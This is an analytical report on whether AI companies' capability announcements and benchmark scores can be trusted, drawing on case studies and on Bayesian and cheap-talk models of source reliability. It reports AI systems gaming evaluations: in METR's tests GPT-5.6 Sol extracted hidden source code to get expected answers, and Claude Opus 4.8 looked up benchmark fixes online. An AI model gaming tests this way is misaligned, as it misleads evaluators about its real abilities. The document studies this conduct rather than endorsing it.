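| Claim | Correctness | Where the ideas came from | Human part | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Confirmed by experts and in Lean, given two published theorems | The model, using existing number theory | People chose the problems and improved the text | Good, with follow-up papers |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Lean proof accepted; the written proof needs its own check | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme; further credit disputed | Staff managed the agents' search | Poor in late September |
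| Yang–Mills existence | Five physicists satisfied; Lean code public | Balaban's programme | OpenAI has said little | Poor; written proof withheld |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis | Output released; experts had only begun work in late October | Not yet clear | OpenAI has said little | Too early to tell |
| Riemann hypothesis | Confirmed by several independent kernels | Alpöge and Claude; exact shares unclear | Alpöge steered the research | Partial, from an unfinished guide |
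| Navier–Stokes without a force | Not fully checkable as of 22 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI assistance | Exact shares unclear | Too early to tell |

Whether the results were new has been less of a problem for these claims than for the Erdős claims of October 2025, probably because the problems are more famous. Specialists would have noticed a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The risk remains for lesser-known problems. TechSpot reported that some mathematicians said an Erdős solution announced by OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic in January 2026 resembled earlier human work.

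The record is weakest on understanding, and the Navier–Stokes manuscript is the clearest example. Three days after its release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians, NPR reported. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and publicise new results, but said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue them.

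A company that mainly wants to demonstrate its model's ability can stop once Lean accepts the proof. Mathematicians usually want to understand the proof as well, because they value it partly for methods they can use elsewhere. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quoted Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who said that a proof of the hypothesis that was both correct and understood could be "something like a Rosetta Stone" connecting different branches of mathematics.

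## How often do companies' benchmark scores survive an outside check?

An outsider has to run the model again to check a benchmark score. Nobody has done this for a representative sample of companies' announced scores. Partial counts suggest that outsiders usually get within a few points of the company's figure when they test the same model in a similar way. The gaps in the best-known disputes were much larger, and much of the argument was about whether the two sides had tested the same thing.

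### What the existing counts show

Epoch AI compared the scores that eight developers reported on GPQA Diamond with the results of its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each developer. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

| Model | Announced score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
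| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

The average difference between the reported scores and those from the outside check was 0.7 points, or 1.1 without Mistral's model, whose reported score came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

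However, the comparison could not have detected a small bias. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of two to three points, so a company could have added three points to its score without failing the check. Six of the seven companies that measured their own models reported a higher score than Epoch AI did, which suggests a slight upward bias but could be chance.

Choosing one model per company also left out at least one large gap. Anthropic claimed 65% on the same questions for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings, but added that testers often don't report their settings, which makes the exact cause hard to find.

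Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), compiled a larger count for the project *Close, But How Close?* (2026). By March 2026 Donahue had found 194 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval, 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

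This is the best available estimate of the typical gap, but it is rough. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, AI models matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases. Pairing a stronger version of a model with a weaker one would create a gap unrelated to the company's honesty. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method. The same page describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0.

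Neither count used a random sample of announced scores, and most scores never get an outside check. Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, reports that only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks had enough data for a comparison. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. AI models extracted the data for that study, so its counts are approximate. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) says outside checks usually come weeks to months after release, by which time most of the publicity is over.

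An error of five points matters little if a model's score has risen from 20% to 60%, but it can reverse the order of two rivals, and companies often advertise much smaller leads. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on a test of general knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that a marginal lead in an average score can't support the claim that a model is the best available.

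### Accurate scores from different tests

Lawrence Chan reached a similar view in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* in 2024, finding that companies' specific benchmark claims were "almost always correct" but that their headline claims often misled readers. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on the general-knowledge test, using a prompt that told the model to reason step by step. The rival models in the same chart were tested without that instruction. Under their conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI mentioned its own method in the caption but did not make clear that the other models had used a different one.

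Another flaw in Anthropic's comparison was that it used year-old scores for GPT-4, which OpenAI had since improved. Chan found that the newer version beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where he had scores for both. Copying a rival's published scores costs little and is common. Türkoğlu found that 22 of the 40 reports had copied some or all of their rivals' scores, while eight had rerun the rival models under a single set-up.

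The harness can make an even larger difference, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the olympiad problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. A company can also leave out some of a benchmark's problems. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of difficulties with the computing set-up.

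These problems can also make a model look worse than it is. Outsiders often reach a model through another firm's servers, and Epoch AI found that some of these servers returned empty answers or cut them off early. An evaluator who counts such answers as wrong will underrate the model. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on a simulated customer-service test through its own interface than through a standard one. Epoch AI has also had trouble with its own set-up. Many models' scores rose when it upgraded its version of SWE-bench Verified, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A lower outside score is therefore not enough to show that the company exaggerated.

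### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a score began on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. The Decoder reported that the previous record was 2.0%. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems from Epoch AI, separate from its later collection of open Erdős problems. Epoch AI had kept the set unpublished so that AI companies could not train on it.

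On the day of the announcement, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, a contractor complained in an online forum that many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about that support. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that its contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's involvement earlier. OpenAI had both the questions and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold.

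In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Gary Marcus used the headline's adjectives to describe how OpenAI had presented o3. OpenAI's staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide the model's development.

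The secrecy gave readers good reason to want another test, but it was not evidence that the score was false. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld problems, according to The Decoder.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. This was close to the lower of two scores in the original announcement, which Glazer noted in a forum comment were 10% or less and at least 25%. Compared with the higher score, Epoch AI's result made it look as though OpenAI had more than doubled the true figure. But Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, pointed out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December and that the set of problems had changed since then.

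Glazer did not know what OpenAI had done to get the higher score. He suggested some mixture of extra computation, tools, a better harness and voting among several answers, and was fairly sure that the public could not get the same performance. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of the problems with a programming tool, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own harness.

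Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed or disproved the 25.2% score. The headline was misleading mainly about test conditions and access, since customers could not use the system that earned the score. The score was a poor guide to the o3 they got in April, but it did not exaggerate how capable such models would become. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

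### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated *d* points above another should win a proportion 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. A model with a 35-point lead should win about 55% of the time.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for the Maverick model, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

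The votes for the experimental version were real, so the rating accurately measured that model's popularity. But visitors' votes depend partly on tone, length, formatting and even emoji, as the opinion piece *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) complains, and a company can tune a model for these without making it better at anything else. Customers could learn very little about the product from the ranking. Meta's GPQA score for Maverick, from the same launch, roughly held up, as it was within three points of Epoch AI's.

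Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. A few large companies could test many variants and publish only the results they liked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of those companies, and LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

Even without any tuning, choosing the best of many variants inflates a score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating contains a random error with standard deviation *s*. The highest rating will then be about 2*s* too high on average. New votes after the launch would gradually remove this inflation, but not the advantage of having found the variant whose style voters like best.

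### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

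The first, the Standard harness, treats all companies' models alike. During a game, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

The difference was even larger when the model did less reasoning. At "low" reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. At "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best score with the Standard harness.

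OpenAI had argued for such a change in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. With the two settings enabled, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs support the company's claim that the official test had understated what its models could do in normal use.

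Many journalists then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what OpenAI's customers can expect. Neither score shows that Astra has artificial general intelligence, the ability to learn anything a person can. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that, because the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules and the real world is much messier.

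### Faulty tests and copied answers

Even a fair comparison can fail if the test is faulty. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real open-source project. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, and engineers checked every problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and advised other companies to stop reporting the score.

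The auditors took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. For example, a fix could pass one hidden test only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could pass none of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The record when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, so flaws in the test partly explained the apparent limit of the models' ability.

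Contamination pushed scores the other way. OpenAI showed that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. Nobody knows how large the two errors are for a given model, so there is no simple way to correct its score.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes, while others were too lax and accepted incomplete ones. The best model scored 80.3%, but by that estimate only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so it must have passed some broken ones, and lax tests are one likely reason.

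Another reason is that models could look up the answers. The software company Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score dropped by a similar amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because of copying.

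Such faults can inflate scores by 45 to 100 percentage points, according to *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), which compares scores with and without a known shortcut in five cases. In the worst case, a faulty scoring system gave full marks to an empty submission. The researchers could measure only cases where they had a fair score for comparison, so these figures don't show how common such faults are.

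### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had to decide how to handle this cheating.

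METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The first method may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The second credits the model with work it did not do. The third discards most of the evidence about long tasks, which was already scarce. The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

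METR, the outside evaluator, did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based that judgment partly on other benchmark scores that came from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on such information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

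## How much should past overclaims lower belief in the next announcement?

Outside checks usually arrive after most of the publicity, so on the day of an announcement a reader has little to go on except the claim and the record of whoever made it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in response to evidence, past overclaims can justify much lower belief in a new claim before a good check, but they usually make little difference afterwards.

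### Belief before and after a check

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the announcement = odds before it × P(announced if true) / P(announced if false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the announcement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

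Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system can do some task, which means odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the company would announce the ability 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, whether through dishonesty or carelessness. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so an announcement raises the odds to 9 to 4 and the probability to 69%.

If past overclaims convince the reader that the company would announce a false claim 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 3, and the announcement raises the probability only to 43%. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 such claims are true. The more careful company announces 180 of the true claims and 80 of the false ones, so 180 of its 260 announcements are true. The less careful company announces the same 180 true claims but 240 false ones, so only 180 of its 420 announcements are true.

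Next, outsiders run a check that passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Passing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 19, and failing divides them by 19.

| Likelihood ratio of the announcement | Before the announcement | After it | If the claim passes the check | If the claim fails the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (careful company) | 20% | 69% | 98% | 11% |
| 3 (careless company) | 20% | 43% | 93% | 4% |
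| 1 (announcement ignored) | 20% | 20% | 83% | 1% |

Distrust lowered the reader's belief in the claim by 26 percentage points before the check, but by less than five after the claim passed. Even someone who treats announcements as no evidence should be 83% confident in the claim once it has passed.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody outside a company sees the claims it considers and drops. Multiplying by 19 also assumes that the check's errors are unrelated to the company's, so approval from a referee who shares the company's blind spot should raise belief much less. A check also covers only the part of a claim that it tests. Lean could have confirmed all ten of the Erdős solutions from October 2025 without revealing that other people had already published them.

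### Surprising claims

More surprising claims need stronger evidence. If a company is nine times as likely to announce a result when it is true as when it is false, the announcement raises a 50% belief to 90%, but a 5% belief to only 32%. A company that is equally careful about every claim will therefore have a worse record if it makes bolder claims.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence", which for testimony means weighing past cases where similar testimony proved true against those where it proved false. He advised more suspicion when witnesses "have an interest in what they affirm", as AI companies do. His test for miracles sounds stricter, since he would accept testimony only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

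In the example above, the chance that the claim is true and the careful company announces it is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. The chance that it is false and the company announces it is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. The first is higher, so the claim passes Hume's test. For the careless company, the chance that the claim is false and announced is 24%, so the same claim fails because 24% is higher than 18%.

Hume assumes that past experience is a good guide to what can happen. He says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled it, but the prince was wrong. Someone who judges AI announcements by what last year's models could do risks the same mistake. Public models fell short of a bronze medal on the 2025 olympiad problems, but a year later several earned full or nearly full marks in unofficial tests. Hume's rule still works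 in a field that changes this quickly, but the prior belief should reflect the recent rate of progress as well as the latest known ability.

### How a claim can count against its source

A surprising claim can also reduce trust in whoever makes it. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, measure the reliability of a report as 1 − *q*/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the source makes the report if it is true and *q* is the chance if it is false. A source that answers at random scores 0 and a perfectly truthful one scores 1. The careful company in the example scores 0.89 and the careless one 0.67. This measure differs from the share of a source's claims that prove true, which also depends on how bold the claims are.

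Readers seldom know *p* and *q*, so the two philosophers also developed a model in which the reader learns about the claim and the source together. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain it. The source is either a perfect truth-teller, with probability *r*, or a randomiser that asserts the claim with probability *a* whether or not it is true. If the claim starts with probability *h*, then after the source asserts it:

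P(claim is true) = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / {*h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*}

P(source is a truth-teller) = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and its source is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a randomiser that flips a fair coin to decide whether to assert it. If the source asserts the claim, the probability that the claim is true rises to 43%, and the probability that the source is a truth-teller falls to 29%. A reader can therefore consistently trust a company less because of an announcement and still think the announced claim more likely to be true than before. McGrew (2025) makes the same point about witnesses in general in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*.

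Agreement from other sources can restore the lost trust. If a second source of the same kind independently makes the same claim, belief in the claim rises to 69% and belief in the first source recovers to 46%. A third source raises these to 87% and 58%, leaving the first source more credible than it was at the start. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that people's judgements in experiments showed the same dip and recovery.

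McGrew makes an exception for some improbable reports. A witness who reports the winning number in a fair lottery loses no credibility, even though that number was very unlikely to win, because a mistaken witness could just as easily have named any other number. Likewise, a benchmark score of exactly 62.7% is not suspicious merely because nobody would have predicted that exact figure. This reasoning does not extend to a score far above everyone else's.

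The recovery depends on the sources being independent. Bovens and Hartmann require each source to learn about a fact only by observing it, without influence from the others. Ten newspapers that repeat a company's press release do not meet that standard and should count roughly as one source. Madsen and colleagues also consider sources that never confer but share a background, such as doctors who all took the same poor course. The AI judges that marked NVIDIA's olympiad proofs showed a somewhat similar pattern, as two separate sets of them were too generous on the same two problems.

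The model's main weakness here is its assumption that a source is either perfect or random. Merdes and colleagues point out that under the original model, a source that contradicts itself even once cannot be reliable, so nothing it reports can then change the reader's mind. One confirmed overclaim would have the same effect, which would justify the most severe distrust. But real companies are reliable to different degrees, and a model of their records should allow for that.

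### Counting successes as well as failures

A source's reliability is the share of its claims that prove true when checked. One suitable model for this unknown share is a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Its two parameters work like counts of true and false claims, and its mean is the true count divided by the total. Each newly checked claim adds one to the appropriate count.

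A reader who starts at Beta(8, 2), as though eight of ten earlier claims had proved true, expects a reliability of 0.80. Three failed claims change the distribution to Beta(8, 5), with a mean of 0.62. But if the company also made twelve claims that proved true over the same period, the result is Beta(20, 5), and the mean is 0.80 again. The reader should be more confident in that figure than at the start, because the standard deviation has fallen from 0.12 to 0.08.

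An estimate that counts only failures can never rise. If a company makes 200 announcements and 190 are sound, a reader who starts at Beta(8, 2) and hears only about the ten failures will arrive at 0.40, while one who counts all 200 will arrive at 0.94. The first reader's estimate will keep falling with each new failure, however rare failures are.

A claim must also have a definite outcome before it enters the count. Without one, it would be easy to count a claim as a success because it sounded plausible or as a failure because it did not. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that updated their trust in this way, raising it when a report matched what they already believed and lowering it when it did not. After ten reports, their beliefs were about as accurate as those of an agent that never changed its trust. Neither kind of agent could recognise a consistent liar that it had started out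 trusting slightly. The researchers conclude that existing models can't solve the problem without a record of past predictions and their outcomes. Open disputes over AI announcements, such as the one over Anthropic's enzyme system, should therefore not be counted yet.

Even a complete record of past claims can mislead if reliability varies with the stakes. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is uncertain about a speaker's motives. The speaker can gain credibility by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from using that credibility to deceive the listener. A hundred accurate benchmark scores might therefore be weak evidence about a claim made just before a company sells shares to the public.

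Cashing in works only if people believe the lie long enough for it to be profitable. Anthropic was about to go public when Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Lean community gave its verdict within a day, so a false claim would have had little time to raise the share price. Sobel's argument is more worrying for claims that bring a large immediate reward but take a long time to check, such as a forecast of how a model will transform medicine.

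### When one failure is evidence about another claim

A failure at one company is evidence about its rivals only if the same cause applies to them. AI companies compete for many of the same customers and investors, so they have similar incentives to exaggerate. If one of them gets away with an overclaim, that is some evidence that others could too.

*Markets for Rhetorical Services* describes an extreme historical case. Pamphlets for Dr. Shoop's Restorative, a patent medicine, contained outright lies, which at first increased sales of the firm's tonics. But customers came to realise that any firm could make fantastic claims, however bad its products, and grew so sceptical that the American advertising market essentially collapsed. It was reasonable to extend distrust from one maker to another because honest and dishonest firms could print the same words. Such distrust is much less justified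 when a claim comes with something a dishonest firm could not produce.

Companies also share methods, so a faulty coding benchmark can distort every company's score even if they all report their results honestly. By contrast, Kevin Weil said he had misread a colleague's post about the Erdős problems. If so, his mistake is useful evidence about his next post, weaker evidence about a paper by other people at OpenAI, and almost no evidence about a benchmark score from Google. Madsen and colleagues explain that reliability depends on both expertise and trustworthiness. An honest speaker may know too little about the subject, and that kind of failure is a poor reason to suspect other people of lying.

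A rough way to allow for this is to count a rival's failure as a fraction of a failure. Nobody can calculate the right fraction precisely, but if it is one-third, three rival failures lower the mean of Beta(8, 2) from 0.80 to only 0.73. It would be inconsistent to count rivals' failures but not their successes, so successes should get the same weight. Twelve rival successes would bring the mean back to 0.80.

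The kind of statement often matters more than which company made it. An executive can write a post in a minute, and often nobody checks it first. Technical reports give outsiders more to examine, although they can leave out failed attempts or important test conditions. A machine-checked proof is much harder to fake, provided somebody has confirmed that its formal statement matches the claim. *Signaling Games (2007)* contrasts messages that cost nothing to send with celebrity endorsements, which cost money and perhaps put a reputation at risk, and with diplomas, which people can reasonably assume are not forged. Executives' posts are close to the messages that cost nothing, and machine-checked proofs are closer to the diplomas.

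Readers should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of statement. Weil's post overclaimed, but the technical report a month later described the same ten solutions accurately. Even the Navier–Stokes documents, which were released together, deserved different amounts of trust, because the Lean code proved the theorem while parts of the manuscript's argument remained unchecked. None of the six best-known overclaims involved a machine-checked proof, so they are a good reason to be wary of posts and demonstrations but give little reason to doubt a proof that several independent kernels have accepted.

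### Cheap talk

People who completely distrust announcements assume that companies' words carry no information because companies want to impress. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning claims that a speaker can make freely and a listener cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased speaker can still convey some information, but only in broad categories.

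In a simple version of their model, a system's true ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the company always wants readers to rate it 0.1 too high. Readers can't trust a precise figure, because the company would inflate it. But they can trust the company's choice between two vague messages, such as "modest" for an ability below 0.3 and "impressive" for one above. Readers who understand this will estimate 0.15 after the first message and 0.65 after the second. If the true ability is exactly 0.3, the company would like readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. It does better with "modest" below that point and with "impressive" above it.

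As the bias grows, the lower category shrinks. Once the company wants to inflate its ability by 0.25 or more, no message is informative. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a speaker can reveal everything when speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, but listeners might as well ignore the speaker when their interests are directly opposed. AI companies are somewhere in between, because they benefit from inflated expectations but lose customers if their products disappoint. An announcement of a "breakthrough" may therefore be evidence that a company thinks it has something good, but the word isn't a reliable guide to how good.

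The cheap-talk model fits forecasts about the future of science quite well, because nobody can check them at the time, but it fits a published proof badly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and claims that the listener can verify at the other, where the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

### What silence reveals

When a claim can be verified, omitted information can reveal as much as stated information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say nothing, but cannot lie. If a label promises "at least six apples", a rational buyer should conclude that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.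 Without a label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers who foresee this will disclose the exact number.

Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year. In a later article, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), he asks readers to imagine investors watching a firm's "impressive demonstration of its new technology". The firm has chosen what to show, so a sensible investor would ask why it did not show something even better.

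The same reasoning applies when a company reports a success rate without saying how many attempts the system made at each problem. A rate of 89% could come from a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts and gets ten per problem, or one that succeeds on about 2% and gets 100. By Grossman's argument, a company with the better model would have disclosed the number of attempts, so a reader who sees no number should assume the worst.

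This conclusion requires that the seller know the facts and be able to reveal them at almost no cost, and that buyers be able to verify what the seller reveals. Grossman excludes boasts such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because they are hard to verify. Claims that a model is "the most capable" are also hard to verify.

Companies also have innocent reasons for silence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests sometimes give inconclusive results. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has bad results or inconclusive ones, so silence is weaker evidence of bad results. An AI company may not have run a particular test, or may want to keep a method from its rivals. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) points out that firms, defendants and politicians often stay silent even though their audiences are suspicious of silence.

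Real audiences may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory on 212 students at New York University. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, the second player should guess 1 whenever the first stays silent.

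Players whose secret number was 4 or 5 reported it almost every time, but those with a 2 reported it only 41% of the time. When a player stayed silent, the secret number averaged 1.58, but the other player's guess averaged 2.02. Guesses improved after the experimenters showed players how often others had reported each number. The students played a simplified game for small sums, but the result suggests that readers can be too trusting about what an announcement omits, even if they are too suspicious of its claims.

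When an AI announcement omits a fact, the omission is most informative if the company must know the fact and could disclose it without helping a competitor. This is usually true of the number of attempts behind a score, but usually not of training details.

### Acting on a doubtful claim

A reader can sometimes decide how to act on an announcement without knowing whether it is true. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the claim were true. On average, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the claim's probability is greater than *C*/*L*.

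Suppose a company announces that its model can find serious flaws in widely used software. If the claim is true, a bank could avoid a $20 million loss by spending $1 million on a review of its systems. The review is worthwhile if the probability is above 5%, so the bank should go ahead whether it believes the claim at 69% or at 43%. Now suppose a publisher is thinking of replacing its translators with a new model. It would gain $1 million if the model works as advertised and lose $4 million if it doesn't, so it needs to be at least 80% confident. It should wait for a check, even if the company has been careful in the past. The company's record changes the decision only when the required probability falls between 43% and 69%.

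Madsen and colleagues mention the fable of the boy who cried wolf, whose false alarms led the villagers to stop trusting him, "with disastrous consequences". The villagers were right to trust him less, but they may have been wrong to stop checking. Suppose one alarm in twenty was genuine, and losing the flock was 100 times as bad as walking up the hill. Answering all twenty alarms would then save the flock, and the twenty walks together would be only a fifth as bad as losing it.

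A company that profits when people prepare can abuse this reasoning by describing a loss so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify paying for precautions. The estimate of the loss should therefore come from someone else. Precautions are also safer if they are useful even when the claim is false. The bank's review, for example, would probably find some ordinary flaws anyway. The case for acting early is weaker when a good check is due soon and little can go wrong in the meantime. It made sense to wait a day for the Lean community's verdict on the Riemann hypothesis, but a bank that waits months for someone to test a model's hacking ability may be attacked with that model before the results arrive.

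## Do sceptics generalise too far from the memorable failures?

Most readers judge an announcement by the examples that come to mind, not by working out a likelihood ratio. For many people, those examples are failures such as the ten Erdős problems or the Gemini video. Psychologists have good evidence that people generalise too far from memorable examples, though most of it comes from topics other than AI. This evidence doesn't establish that the sceptics have made that mistake, but their forecasts help to show whether they have.

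### Memorable failures and lost trust

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a list naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other, then said which sex had appeared more often. About four in five chose the sex with the famous names, although that group was smaller. Anyone who estimates the failure rate of AI announcements from memory has the same problem. Famous successes are easy to recall too, so someone who thinks first of AlphaFold may underestimate the rate.

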